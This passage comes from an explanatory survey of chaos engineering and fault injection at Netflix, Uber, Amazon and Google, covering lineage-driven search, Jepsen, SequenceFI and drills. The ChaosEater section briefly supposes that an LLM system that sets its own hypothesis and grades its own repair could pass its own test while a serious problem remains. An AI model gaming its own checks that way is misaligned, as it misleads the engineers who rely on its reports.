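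Tucker describes another interaction, which ChAP caught without injecting a fault. Engineers were replacing a service that tells a device how to play a film, and they sent the experimental group to the new version. It returned the same items as the old one but listed some of them in a different order. A later step, in which the device requests a licence to play the film, unintentionally depended on the original order. Licence requests failed, and ChAP stopped the test in about a minute. An engineer testing only the new service would have seen correct answers. Using real devices, a control group and a measure that covered the whole process helped reveal the failure.

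Engineers could find some weaknesses without an experiment once Monocle displayed settings side by side, because they could see contradictions between them. In one of Jones's examples, engineers had set two timeouts in different places. A wrapper times out after 500 milliseconds, but the call inside it may take 600 before its one retry, so the retry has no chance to finish. After seeing the same patterns in many failed experiments, the team learned to recognise them in the configuration and could run fewer experiments. This suggests that some interactions are hard to foresee only because the relevant facts are scattered, and that a good inventory of those facts can replace some experiments.

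People still had to interpret the results of the automated experiments. A member of Hochstein's team had to confirm that each apparent weakness was real before reporting it, which the team found slow and tedious. Netflix sometimes switched Monocle off because it was finding problems faster than the team could analyse them. A fault may also appear far from its cause. In the Gremlin interview, Tucker describes a fallback that passes correctly through several services and then fails on a viewer's television because the device cannot handle it. The published accounts do not give the number of experiments or weaknesses, so readers cannot calculate how often an experiment found a weakness.

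### What Netflix missed

Hochstein and colleagues report one experiment that gave false reassurance. They made calls to a service return errors, and the rest of the system kept working. But Netflix still had an incident when none of that service's servers appeared in the registry that clients use to find them. FIT could produce only one type of error at each injection point, so the experimenters could not have tested both returned errors and missing servers in the same way.

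ChAP may also miss serious harm to a small group of users. Suppose one brand of television accounts for 0.1 percent of viewing and cannot play anything during an experiment. Stream starts in the experimental group would fall by 0.1 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Counting errors instead would make the problem easier to see, but error counts are unreliable for the same reason that they trigger false stops. Including more users of that television in the experiment could also help, but the engineers were reluctant to expose more of them to harm.

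Netflix avoids some experiments because it would not notice the damage. Tucker advises against using this method for services that have little traffic or do not directly affect the available measures. In 2021 Netflix did not run such tests on signup services because it could not monitor signups well enough. The early version of ChAP also could not inject faults into a service's startup calls, since these do not come from a viewer's request.

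### Uber's test accounts

A failure can do more harm at Uber than at Netflix, because a rider whose app fails may be stranded. A single trip request passes through about 500 services and involves more than 30,000 calls between them. Uber assigns each service to a tier, from 0 for the most critical to 5 for the least. Services in tiers 2 to 5 are non-critical, and losing one should not prevent anyone from requesting a trip. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was true for people using the app.

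They combined two existing systems. Uber's fault injection platform, uHavoc, works much like FIT. A label on the request causes calls between chosen services to fail, time out or slow down. The other system, DragonCrawl, uses a language model to operate the app. The model receives a text description of the screen, a goal and a list of its previous actions, and selects what to tap next. To test a trip, one agent acts as the rider and another as the driver.

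An ordinary automated test follows a fixed script and breaks if a button moves or a screen loads slowly, and slow screens are common when services are failing. Testing 61 user flows (complete tasks, such as requesting a trip or ordering a meal) in 50 cities under seven fault scenarios would take 21,350 scripts. DragonCrawl needs only the goal and a short checklist for each flow. A test passes if DragonCrawl reaches the final screen in time. It also answers yes-or-no questions about the screenshots, such as whether the driver's details appeared.

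The faults affected only requests from test accounts. Marcano and colleagues say that Uber could not accept the risk of stranding a rider, and that engineers were sceptical about fault injection until they saw that it could not affect real customers. Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi (2022) explain in *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* that Uber labels each request as test or production to keep the two apart. Test requests can pass through the same services and databases as real ones, but Uber does not match test riders with real drivers, and failed test requests do not page the engineers on call.

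It is less clear how many of the chaos tests used production services. Marcano and colleagues describe their system as operating in production, but they also write that chaos testing can only be done in staging, a separate test environment, because of the danger to riders.

Each test with faults had a matching test without them. Uber's engineers change the apps and services constantly, so a flow may fail for reasons unrelated to the experiment. If the fault-free run fails too, the injected fault probably did not cause the failure.

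### What Uber found

The system has carried out more than 180,000 runs since early 2024, covering 47 of the 61 critical flows. People still test the other 14, which involve checking legal documents and photographs. Marcano and colleagues estimate that the automated runs would have taken testers 39,000 hours, at 13 minutes per run.

The runs exposed 23 weaknesses, which Uber calls resilience risks. Twelve were in the highest severity class because they would have stopped people from requesting trips or meals, or drivers from completing trips. Nine would have affected payments or memberships, and two would have affected smaller products. Two of the 23 made the app crash, which tests of the servers alone could not have shown. No one had found any of the 23 by other means, although engineers using uHavoc with other kinds of test had already found more than 80 risks by early 2024.

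About 70 percent of the weaknesses were non-critical services that broke critical flows. Incorrect timeouts accounted for 15 percent, missing fallbacks for 10 percent and badly set circuit breakers for 5 percent. (A circuit breaker stops a client from calling a service that keeps failing.) In 13 of the 23 cases, the failure of a tier 2 service broke a tier 1 service. In one case, a tier 5 service took down an important payment feature. In another, a staging service was communicating with a production service in a way that could have affected payments.

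The 70 percent figure partly reflects what the engineers chose to test. They injected faults only where the flow should have survived, so they were looking for violations of the tier rule. The figure does not show that this type of weakness causes 70 percent of Uber's outages.

Uber found most of the weaknesses between February and May 2024, though the tests have continued every night since. The decline in discoveries shows that Uber had found most of what these faults could reveal in these flows. Marcano and colleagues expect the tests to catch mainly new weaknesses that later changes introduce. The 3/*n* bound does not apply to untested flows, such as booking at an airport that has its own screens, which may have weaknesses that a test in another location would never reach.

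Repairs took much longer than discovery. The median repair took 64 days, although teams usually fixed weaknesses found since February 2024 in under 45. Uber aims to fix a bug that prevents trips or orders within one day. Teams had to balance repairing weaknesses that were not yet affecting customers against their other commitments, and a repair might require an engineer to review hundreds of calls involving other teams' services. When Marcano and colleagues reported their results, teams had fixed 17 of the weaknesses, were working on three and had left three open.

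The overall pass rate was 99.27 percent, so roughly 1,300 of the 180,000 runs failed. The language model's mistakes caused failures in 0.4 percent of runs, which would be more than half of all failures. Marcano and colleagues say these mistakes are easy to recognise and nobody investigates them individually.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Netflix: ChAP | Uber: uHavoc and DragonCrawl |
|---|---|---|
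| Who receives the faults | A small share of customers, such as 1 percent | Test accounts only |
| Types of fault | Errors and delays | Errors, timeouts and delays |
| Services broken at once | Usually one | A chosen group, or all non-critical services |
| Comparison | Control group at the same time | Identical run without faults |
| Main measure | Stream starts | Whether the agent completes the task |
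| Cost of finding a weakness | Some customers cannot watch for a few minutes | Little or none for customers |

Netflix's design includes conditions that Uber's leaves out. Its experiments use real customer traffic, which comes from thousands of types of device and in realistic volume. Uber's system averages about 1,000 runs a day, far too few to fill a thread pool as the delayed calls did at Netflix. A fault limited to those runs also cannot set off a retry storm among millions of real apps. Uber's engineers accepted that they could not simulate lost network packets, faults in storage systems or failures at outside payment and map providers.

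Uber's design is better at finding complete failures that affect few people. If a flow cannot finish, one run may be enough to show it, whereas ChAP has to find a statistical difference between groups. DragonCrawl also checks the screen, so it can detect a missing price even if the trip goes ahead. However, its test can still pass despite delays that would make many riders give up. When tier 2 services failed, the median time to complete a trip test rose from 166 to 188 seconds, and the slowest 1 percent of runs took at least 260 seconds instead of 213. If the delays were long, the agent sometimes looked for another way to request the trip, though Marcano and colleagues point out that no workaround can produce the final screen if the essential service is broken.

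Because no customers are at risk, Uber can also break many services together. If a trip succeeds with every non-critical service down, none of them is essential to it, and one run replaces hundreds of separate experiments. This reasoning assumes that breaking more services never makes a trip more likely to succeed, which is not always true. For example, service A might react to a fault by flooding service B with requests. If the experimenter has already broken the connection to B, the requests never reach it, and the test misses the problem.

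When such a test fails, engineers have to work out which service was responsible. Uber automated part of this by ranking the network requests that the app made before the failure. Each request's score is the product of four numbers, based on the type of response, how rarely the request fails in normal runs, the tier of the service and how relevant a language model judges the request to be. The true cause ranked first in 50 percent of cases and in the top five in 88 percent. The weights favour familiar kinds of failure. An error from a tier 5 service counts for a tenth as much as one from tier 0, even though a tier 5 service caused one of Uber's least expected problems. A request that appears to have succeeded counts for a fifth as much as a server error, so a wrong answer with no error signal would tend to rank low.

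### Hidden dependencies and true interactions

Most of the 23 weaknesses Uber found were single hidden dependencies, in which one service failed, another turned out to need it, and the user could not finish the task. These and the missing fallbacks make up about 80 percent of the total. In principle, an engineer could have found each of them by examining one call and asking what would happen if it failed. But a single trip request involves 30,000 calls and nobody was going to check them all, so the experiments were valuable mainly because they saved that labour.

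The remaining 20 percent, four or five weaknesses, involved timeouts and circuit breakers. These are more likely to be true interactions, because the right timeout depends on how the other parts behave. Marcano and colleagues do not describe the individual cases in enough detail to be sure. At Netflix, the thread pool problem and the change in list order were clearly interactions, while the broken fallbacks were closer to hidden dependencies. Without totals from Netflix, no one can calculate the proportion of interactions there.

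Both platforms are poorly suited to finding failures that require two particular faults. Monocle breaks one dependency at a time, and Uber's broad tests break whole groups without trying the combinations within them. Netflix did search for combinations separately, in App Boot, the process that starts its app. Tucker told Gremlin that most of Netflix's outages are "some crazy combination of things going wrong" rather than problems engineers can easily check for. Tucker thinks chaos engineering removes the predictable failures and leaves people on call to deal with the rest.

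Neither study measures how many outages the experiments prevented. Hochstein and colleagues write that the weaknesses could have led to outages, but do not compare outage rates before and after. Marcano and colleagues make the stronger claim that Uber's 23 weaknesses would have become production incidents, which is true only if the services concerned would eventually have failed in the way that uHavoc imitated. The severity classes describe how bad the result would be, not how likely it is. Because repairs took a long time, Uber could have estimated this likelihood by counting how many of the weaknesses caused an incident before they were repaired, but the study gives no such figure.

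Uber has reason to expect these faults when it loses a region, because it then deliberately shuts down non-critical services elsewhere to make room for trips and orders. A hidden dependency on one of those services, even if it had been harmless for years, could stop people from requesting trips while the company was trying to recover.

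## Searching for harmful combinations of faults

Monocle and Uber's tests can both miss a failure that needs two particular faults, and there are too many pairs to try them all. Lineage-driven fault injection reduces the number of combinations to test by studying requests that succeeded. Engineers trace the data and messages that led to a good result, which are called its "lineage", a term from databases. They then work out which sets of faults would have prevented that result and inject only those. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) introduced the method, and Netflix then tried it on live traffic.

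### Working backwards from a success

In *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, Alvaro and Andrus explain the method with a client that saves a value in a database. The client broadcasts the value twice, and two servers, replicas A and B, each store a copy. The value is safe as long as at least one replica receives it from either broadcast and keeps it. This gives four routes to success: A through broadcast 1, A through broadcast 2, B through broadcast 1 and B through broadcast 2.

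A fault blocks a route if it hits either the replica or the broadcast on that route. If A and B stand for crashed replicas, and 1 and 2 for lost broadcasts, a set of faults blocks all four routes when it satisfies this formula:

(A or 1) and (A or 2) and (B or 1) and (B or 2)

The four faults can form 2^4 = 16 sets, including the empty set. Nine of these leave at least one route open. The other seven include both replicas or both broadcasts, so the formula simplifies to (A and B) or (1 and 2). Engineers need to test only those two sets, because the other five add more faults to one of them. Real formulas are much longer, so engineers pass them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula.

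The solver's answer is a prediction, because a trace shows only the routes that the system used in that run. Suppose engineers drop both broadcasts, but the client sends a third because it received no confirmation, and the value is saved. The new trace adds (A or 3) and (B or 3) to the formula, and the minimal sets are now both replicas or all three broadcasts. Each experiment therefore either finds a failure or reveals a route missing from the formula.

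No system would survive if the experimenter could drop every message forever, so the method needs a fault model with limits, such as at most one crashed server and no lost messages after a certain time. Within those limits, the experimenter cannot crash both replicas, and a client that keeps retrying will eventually get through.

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein built Molly, a prototype that simulates programs written in Dedalus, a research language. It found seven critical bugs in 14 fault-tolerant systems, often in a tenth of the runs that random injection needed. For the other seven systems, it ruled out every possible counterexample up to a fixed length of execution. This result is stronger evidence than the clean records discussed earlier, which cover only the fault sets that somebody tried, but it applies only to the simulated program with the given inputs and fault model.

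One bug came from using a sound component where its assumptions did not hold. In a well-known broadcast protocol, each machine that receives a new message forwards it once to all the others. The protocol works if machines can crash but the network never loses a message. When the fault model allowed lost messages, Molly immediately found a case where the protocol failed, because machines never resend a message that was lost.

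Experts already knew about several of the other flaws Molly found, including textbook weaknesses in protocols for committing database transactions. Alvaro and Tymon note that the engineer Kyle Kingsbury had already found one of the bugs, in the replication code of the messaging system Kafka, by hand. These cases show that the search is fast, but they are weaker evidence that it finds problems nobody suspected.

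### From a simulator to live traffic

Netflix could not use Molly unmodified because the company had too many applications to rewrite in Dedalus, and its partners sometimes supplied code without the source. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues therefore replaced the detailed lineage with call graphs, which record the services that took part in each request, and injected faults with FIT, Netflix's existing request-level tool (*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, 2016).

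The team also needed a new definition of success. Some applications returned an "OK" status code even when the viewer saw an error, so the team relied on reports from viewers' devices. Some faults also stopped the devices from reporting errors, so the team treated missing reports as failures. Each experiment affected several requests and counted as finding a bug only if more than 75 percent of them failed. This threshold reduced false alarms, but a fault that broke half of the requests would not have counted as a bug.

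Molly can run the same request repeatedly with different faults. This was harder at Netflix, where the services' data and software changed constantly and repeating a request could change a customer's data. The team instead put requests that used the same set of services into one class and treated them as repetitions of one another. They could then test one set of faults on one viewer's request and the next set on another viewer's request in the same class.

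Netflix's gateway had to assign each request to a class before any service had handled it. The team trained a classifier to predict the class from the request's address, the type of device and other details. It classified a request only when its confidence was high, which probably kept many unusual requests out of the experiments. In their talk, Alvaro and Andrus show a simpler mapping based on the names of the data that the app asks for, such as bookmarks or ratings. Grouping also ignored the order in which services called one another, which Alvaro and colleagues considered unimportant because a fault in any of the services could affect the response whatever the order.

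### How failed experiments reveal fallbacks

The call graph of a successful request doesn't show its fallbacks, because they did not run. The team discovered them by trying to break the request and failing. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications*, give a small example. A request uses four services: API, Review, Rating and Playlist. From the first trace, it looks as if losing any one of them would break the request. Engineers then make Rating fail, but the request succeeds because Review gets the ratings from a cache instead. The formula becomes:

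(API or Review or Rating or Playlist) and (API or Review or Rating cache or Playlist)

Its minimal solutions are API alone, Review alone, Playlist alone, and Rating together with its cache. The search identifies the last pair as worth testing without anyone having to suspect it beforehand.

Netflix's main trial involved App Boot, which loads the data its app needs and the first list of videos. In a simplified version of one experiment, the search selected a crash of the cache that held the finished list. The app still started, and the new trace showed a different service compiling the list with help from several others. After that, the search would fail the cache only together with at least one of the services that had replaced it.

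App Boot touches dozens of services and hundreds of possible injection points, so a brute-force search would need about 2^100 experiments. The guided search covered the space in just under 200. It found 11 new critical failures that could have prevented people from streaming, several of which required a combination of faults. An earlier article in The Register, *Netflix picks up Molly at university, scores harsh character assessment* (February 2016), reported five problems.

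The comparison with 2^100 exaggerates the reduction in experiments. Nearly all of those experiments would break dozens of services at once, and they are unnecessary once a smaller set of faults has broken the request. A more realistic alternative, testing 100 services one at a time and then in pairs, would take 5,050 experiments. The 200 experiments are about 4 percent of that, which is still a large saving. Alvaro and colleagues do not say how many of the 11 failures needed more than one fault, or how many Netflix's engineers would have found with 200 experiments of their own choosing. But the failures were new to a company that already ran regular failure tests, which is better evidence of discovery than most of Molly's results.

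A search that has "covered the space" can still miss harmful combinations of faults. A service missing from the traces cannot appear in the formula, and the search cannot test a fault that FIT cannot inject. The search also assumes that a request that once survived a set of faults will always survive them. Alvaro and Tymon call this a shortcoming because timing in a distributed system is uncertain. After a fallback succeeds once, the search treats it as reliable, even though it may fail when it answers more slowly.

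### Why redundancy makes the search longer

Each independent fallback adds a clause to the formula and can multiply the number of minimal fault sets. If a request has four alternative routes, each with 30 calls and none in common, blocking one call on each route makes the request fail, so there are 30^4 = 810,000 minimal sets. Testing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 15 years. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard solver took over 45 hours to solve the formula for a request with four routes of 30 calls, before any faults were injected.

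Researchers have therefore looked for ways to skip experiments. Cui and colleagues' tool uses two rules. If an error passes unchanged through a chain of callers, the tool does not inject the same fault into the calls further up the chain. If a set of faults breaks a request, the tool skips larger sets that contain it. On Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system, the rules cut the average number of injections from 321 to 39. But the larger sets may cause a different and worse failure. Cui and colleagues report how many injections the tool avoided, but they did not check whether it missed any bugs.

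FastFI discards the old list of candidates each time it finds a new route. On four demonstration systems, it found every harmful combination within the set limits using an average of 163 injections per request, compared with 661 for the original lineage-driven method.

Most demonstration systems have few fallbacks, so Tan and colleagues created redundancy by running several copies of each service. In their case study of an online shop with four copies of each service, every harmful combination of faults consisted of the failure of all four copies of one service. Engineers could have found the same weaknesses by switching off one whole service at a time. The benchmark measures how efficiently a tool searches, but it provides little evidence of whether the tool can find an unforeseen interaction between different services.

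Results from one request may not apply to another. In the shop, a failure of the recommendation service broke the product page and the shopping cart page but not the checkout. Some earlier tools saved time by assuming that callers handle a given fault in the same way, which would have led to a wrong conclusion here.

### Checking answers more strictly

Jepsen, Kingsbury's framework for testing databases, focuses more on recognising failures. It sends reads and writes to a database, injects faults such as crashes and network partitions (in which some machines cannot reach others), and checks the recorded responses against the guarantees in the database's documentation. One common guarantee is linearizability, which means each operation appears to take effect at a single moment between its start and its end. For example, if a client changes a balance from 0 to 1 and receives confirmation, a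 read that starts afterwards must not return 0.

A monitor that counted only errors would record that read as a success. Jepsen can therefore detect silent failures that Netflix's measures would miss. But it needs a precise guarantee to check against, and few complete internet services have one. It also needs an expert to read the documentation, generate suitable operations and decide which sequence of faults might produce a wrong answer. Alvaro and Tymon wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, Kingsbury had found every bug reported through Jepsen.

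Filibuster searches for harmful combinations of faults during software development, using service-level fault injection testing, which *Distributed Execution Indexing* (2022) describes. The developer starts with an ordinary test that passes when nothing goes wrong. A program analyses the code to list the ways each call between services could fail, then reruns the test with every combination of those faults. If service A calls B, C and D, and each call can succeed or fail in two ways, there are 3^3 = 27 cases. With ten calls there are 59,049, so the method depends on keeping tests small or pruning the cases.

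The tool has to identify each call uniquely and consistently across runs. Otherwise it cannot distinguish two identical calls to check whether the second has already been tested. The developer also has to decide how the system should respond to each fault, because the original test describes only what should happen without faults. This exhaustive search can find missing fallbacks before they affect customers, but a developer's test doesn't include production traffic or data.

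### Choosing when the fault happens

The methods described so far mostly choose where to inject a fault, and Alvaro and Andrus listed timing as future work. Timing matters most when a request changes something. Suppose a shop asks a payment service to charge a customer. If the request gets lost, the shop can safely retry. If the charge goes through and only the response gets lost, the shop gets the same timeout, but retrying may charge the customer twice. Netflix's FIT returns an error instead of making the call, so it can imitate only the first case.

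Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SequenceFI*, examined 38,631 operations in eight public collections of API specifications and classified 51 percent as able to change stored data or have some other lasting effect. They describe two other patterns in which timing matters. In one, a signup service commits a new account before a concurrent risk check reports a problem. In the other, a page makes several identical product lookups and goes wrong only if certain ones fail.

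SequenceFI injects a fault at a chosen call only after certain other events have happened. Each call produces four events because the request and the response are each sent and received. The busiest Train Ticket request in the study makes 25 calls, so it produces 100 events. There are 161,700 ways to choose three events as the condition and 25 places to inject the fault, or about four million combinations. SequenceFI avoids trying them one by one. For example, to inject a fault into the second of two identical lookups, it compares recordings of normal runs and finds an event that always comes before the second lookup but not before the first.

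Tan and colleagues tested nine scenarios 50 times each, and the fault occurred at the intended moment in all 450 trials. In a separate comparison on four requests, SequenceFI found a condition that worked on its first attempt every time. A random search that used recorded runs needed 23 attempts on average, and an unguided search needed 726. The unguided search took 3.7 hours on average, and SequenceFI took 17 seconds.

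The researchers had already chosen the target, so these figures measure how accurately the tool hit it, not how well it finds unknown problems. The experiments did show that some of the demonstration systems could carry out an operation twice if a user tried again after an uncertain result. A simpler tool might have found that problem too. A version that could tell requests from responses, but had no timing conditions, hit the right moment in every lost-response trial. It failed in all the scenarios with repeated calls and in one of the three that depended on order. To find the double payment, therefore, engineers mainly need a tool that can drop a response after the work is done.

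### Learned models and automatic experimenters

Machine learning can help select faults when the system under test is too complicated to describe with a short formula. In DriveFI (2019), Jha and colleagues used it to choose driving situations and faults likely to endanger a self-driving car, and tested software from Nvidia and Baidu. They reported finding 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, whereas several weeks of random injection found none. Many of these faults may expose the same weakness, so the total is not a count of separate defects. However, a learned model can steer the search away from dangerous situations unlike any in its training data.

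At Uber, a language model operates the app while engineers choose the faults. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes ChaosEater, which also uses language models to design the experiment. The models need no special training. ChaosEater works on systems that run on Kubernetes, software that starts, restarts and connects programs on a group of machines. The user supplies the system's configuration files and, optionally, instructions. Models with different roles then define the steady state and hypothesis, run the experiment, analyse the result and change the configuration until the system satisfies the hypothesis. The user receives a summary and the modified files.

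*ChaosEater* (2025) reports that its system completed reasonable experiments on one small and one large application, quickly and at low cost. It also reports that the system works only in development environments, can repair only configuration files, and has limited ability to discover vulnerabilities. The last limit may have eased, because language models have improved greatly since early 2025. A more basic difficulty is that the same system chooses the hypothesis, evaluates the result and makes the repair. If it defines the steady state too narrowly, it can repair the configuration and pass its own test while leaving a more serious problem in place.

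Some other tools start from the log of a past failure and search for the fault and timing that will reproduce it. This helps engineers understand an outage and check that they have fixed its cause, but it cannot reveal failures that have not yet occurred.

### What each search takes for granted

| Method | What its users must supply | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage-driven injection | Traces, a fault model and a measure of success | Failures that occur while a working route seems to remain |
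| Jepsen | A precise guarantee and an expert's choice of faults | Harm that the guarantee does not cover |
| Filibuster | Repeatable tests and the right response to each fault | Failures that need production traffic or data |
| SequenceFI | A target and recordings of normal runs | Failures triggered by an event that does not happen or a missed deadline |
| ChaosEater | Configuration files and a development copy | Problems outside the hypothesis it generates |

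None of these methods can produce a new kind of fault. Alvaro and Tymon think this matters less than it seems, because every fault in another service reaches the caller as an error, a corrupted response or a delay. They argue that ordinary tests can cover the first two and conjecture that injecting delays between services would expose most of the remaining bugs in fault handling. Netflix's incident with the missing registry entries is a reason for some caution, because injecting errors had not revealed the problem beforehand.

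Lineage-driven injection also assumes that a request will succeed as long as one complete route remains. This assumption suits failures caused by missing redundancy, but in many emergent failure interactions, one part harms another that was working. If an experiment breaks a cache for a few viewers, the service behind the cache answers their requests, and the search records a working fallback. The search will not test the loss of the cache alone again, although a complete outage could overload that service. To find that failure, engineers would have to repeat the experiment with enough traffic to put a realistic load on the fallback.

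## Drills, case reports and surveys of practitioners

The search tools described so far test how software responds to faults. Recovery from a large outage also depends on people, who have to notice the problem, reach one another, log in and get permission to act. Amazon and Google test how employees handle this with drills, in which organisers switch off something as large as a data centre and staff respond as if the disaster were real. Netflix rehearses the loss of a whole Amazon region and credits those rehearsals with protecting it during a real outage in 2015.

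### Amazon's GameDay

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. Staff learned the scale of the next exercise, which might be the destruction of a full data centre, in companywide briefings. They usually had a few months to prepare but did not know which data centre they would lose or exactly when. The organisers then cut the power and let the systems fail. For one exercise, Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute timetable of a fire and the response to it, and organisers posing as building employees phoned operations staff with updates.

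The power cuts exposed what Robbins calls latent defects, problems that appear only once something else has failed. Some exercises knocked out the monitoring tools that engineers needed to find out what was wrong. A drill can also turn off a system that engineers need for the recovery. Teams had months of warning in which to remove weaknesses, so the problems that surfaced on the day understate what the programme achieved. But the warning made the drill easier than a real disaster.

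### Google's simulated earthquake

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, started a similar programme called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes an annual drill that breaks live systems and keeps key staff, experts and managers from taking part. Staff know the week or month in advance. The drill runs around the clock for three or four days, partly to see how people perform when they are exhausted.

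In one drill, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They took down a data centre that housed internal systems and disconnected the headquarters campus. Several backup arrangements then turned out to be useless:

| Backup arrangement | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Some teams moved services to their own workstations | The campus was offline, and a failure of the login systems locked most teams out of their workstations |
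| Offices elsewhere could take over emergency duty | The change that would redirect alerts to them depended on a system that the outage had affected |
| The system for tracking approvals switched to a backup | All the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change who approves |

Since nobody could work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

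Google also had a written plan for emergency communications. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line held only 40 callers. Then somebody put the call on hold, which played music to everyone else, and the organisers realised they needed a way to remove callers. The first drill could not have exposed these problems with only one person on the call. A drill that goes wrong at an early step reveals little about later steps until engineers fix the problem and repeat the drill.

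Another exercise simulated a long power cut at a data centre, where staff had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers. Krishnan's team expected them to use the documented process for emergency spending. The staff did not know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. A manager could have discovered this more easily by asking the staff how they would pay for fuel, but managers had reason to think they already knew the answer because a written process existed.

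Google's drills also exposed unexpected technical problems. When engineers shut down a network in São Paulo, they lost their links in Mexico because of a dependency nobody had known about. In another drill, many machines failed to come back online after a shutdown, and engineers took a night and a day to discover that the network had run out of temporary addresses to assign. Once, the organisers switched off the building that housed the system for paging engineers. When the system came back, it sent some people thousands of messages, and they could not tell real emergencies from the drill.

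Hundreds of people worked on each drill for several days, and Krishnan acknowledges that the drills caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Teams that already knew their service would fail a test could exempt it, which avoided pointless harm but also removed the weakest services from the exercise. The organisers could test only scenarios they had imagined. After Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in 2012, Krishnan told Network Computing that the storm had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

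### Netflix's simulated loss of a region

Netflix began with the smaller problem of losing one of a region's three availability zones. *Embracing Failure*, a talk by Evans, Netflix's director of operations engineering, lists what went wrong. Connections to the lost zone lingered after traffic should have moved, and some groups of servers were too small for the extra load. Some applications could not call services in another zone. In other cases, mismatched timeouts triggered a fallback that prevented the switch to a healthy zone. This was a true interaction, because a defence against small faults blocked the defence against a large one. Netflix's engineers retreated to moving traffic out of a zone in careful stages, and planned to resume true outage simulations later.

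Chaos Kong redirects a whole region's traffic, and engineers judge the exercise by whether total stream starts stay normal. Basiri and colleagues advise telling the whole organisation about the first runs of any new experiment, including the time, so a region drill need not surprise staff as GameDay did. Predictive scaling adjusts the number of servers to expected traffic, but engineers learned early on to turn it off during a move and use the previous day's server counts. According to QCon New York's *Chaos Kong*, an interview with a Netflix engineer, the load balancers in the healthy regions "get crushed under the load" if engineers simply change the DNS records to send devices elsewhere.

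Evans acknowledged that the exercise was "not a true regional outage simulation". Engineers moved traffic in stages from a region that was still working, and did not recreate a "split brain", in which regions lose contact and each operates as if it were in control. The drill tested whether Netflix could move its traffic and serve it from elsewhere, but not whether engineers could recognise a confusing partial failure and decide to move the traffic.

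### Did the drills save Netflix in September 2015?

On Sunday 20 September 2015, Amazon's DynamoDB database service failed in its main region in the eastern United States. *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) summarises the company's explanation. Storage servers regularly request their assigned parts of the database from an internal service. After a brief network disruption, that service could not respond in time, partly because many customers were using a new indexing feature. The storage servers took themselves offline and kept retrying, and Amazon had to pause their requests before it could add capacity.

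More than 20 other Amazon services failed as a result, and some of the internet's largest sites were intermittently unavailable over six to eight hours. In *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015), published soon afterwards, Netflix reported only "a brief availability blip". It said it had avoided significant harm because Chaos Kong had prepared it for such incidents.

Comparing Netflix with the sites that went down cannot support that claim, because their systems differed. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) notes that IMDb ran in a single zone and Nest in several zones of one region, while Netflix ran in several regions. Even with weekly drills, IMDb would have had no other zone to send its traffic to.

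A fair comparison would be between companies that held drills and companies that didn't, all of which ran in several regions and depended on DynamoDB to a similar degree. If 90 percent of the companies with drills and half of those without them would keep running in such an outage, researchers would need about 20 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Netflix could have made a stronger case on its own by naming a weakness that a drill had exposed and showing that it would have blocked the September move if left unrepaired. Predictive scaling is a plausible candidate, but Netflix's post mentions no particular repair. A comparison with Christmas Eve 2012, when a problem with Amazon's load balancers in one region caused a major Netflix outage, doesn't help much because a different Amazon service failed that time and Netflix had three years in between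 to change its system.

The drills probably helped, since engineers had rehearsed the move they had to make. But no one knows how long Netflix would have been down without that practice, and a company that had built a multi-region system but never drilled might also have had only a few minutes of trouble.

Netflix drew a similar conclusion in 2014, when Amazon restarted about a tenth of its servers because of a security flaw. *How Netflix Handled the AWS Reboot* reports that Netflix's systems coped extremely well and treats this as support for chaos engineering. But staff were on high alert, had discussed their options beforehand and watched the services closely, which could also have helped.

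### A payment system that could not simply stop the experiment

Netflix and Google mostly risked interrupting a service. Adedeji's InfoQ article *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems* (2026) describes experiments on systems that move money. These systems run on Amazon's Elastic Container Service, which starts copies of a program, called tasks, and replaces those that fail.

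One experiment measured how quickly clients stopped calling a dead task. Engineers had set the DNS record's time limit, after which clients should look up the address again, to 60 seconds. Clients took 93 seconds to switch because the Java software and Amazon's network also kept their own copies of the address. Adedeji estimates that, at 400 transactions a second, about 37,000 requests went to the dead task. That estimate counts all the traffic in the period, so the real number would be lower if other tasks were still handling some of it. The engineers cut both the DNS limit and the Java limit to ten seconds.

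In another experiment, engineers added a half-second delay to the database. The system made up to three attempts at each request, with the recommended backoff and jitter, yet it used 2.4 times as many database connections as usual. Adedeji attributes the increase to retries, though slower queries also hold their connections for longer. The system had enough spare connections to cope. One with fewer would have run out, and its team might not have noticed that retries were adding to the load.

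The most serious failure occurred in settlement, the nightly job that submits about 50,000 accumulated transactions to a clearing house. The job ran on discounted servers that Amazon can take back at two minutes' notice. Engineers simulated such an interruption 58 seconds into the 75-second job. This left 14,000 transactions marked as "settlement initiated" in the database, while the clearing house had no record of them. The recovery program could handle transactions that had settled or had not started, but not those in between, so staff spent six hours sorting them out by hand. Adedeji does not explain why the job could not finish within the two minutes. The company moved settlement to servers that Amazon does not reclaim.

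Stopping an experiment may therefore not undo its effects. When engineers stop delaying Netflix's bookmark service, the next request works normally, but a payment that has gone through one stage and not the next stays there after the injected fault is removed. The number of affected servers is also a poor guide to the blast radius, because a single task may be settling thousands of payments. Adedeji recommends starting with services outside the payment path and setting an advance limit on the failure rate or on the age of the oldest unresolved payment. Later experiments run between 3 and 5 a.m., when traffic is lowest, rather than in working hours as at Netflix. This limits the harm but makes failures that depend on load harder to find.

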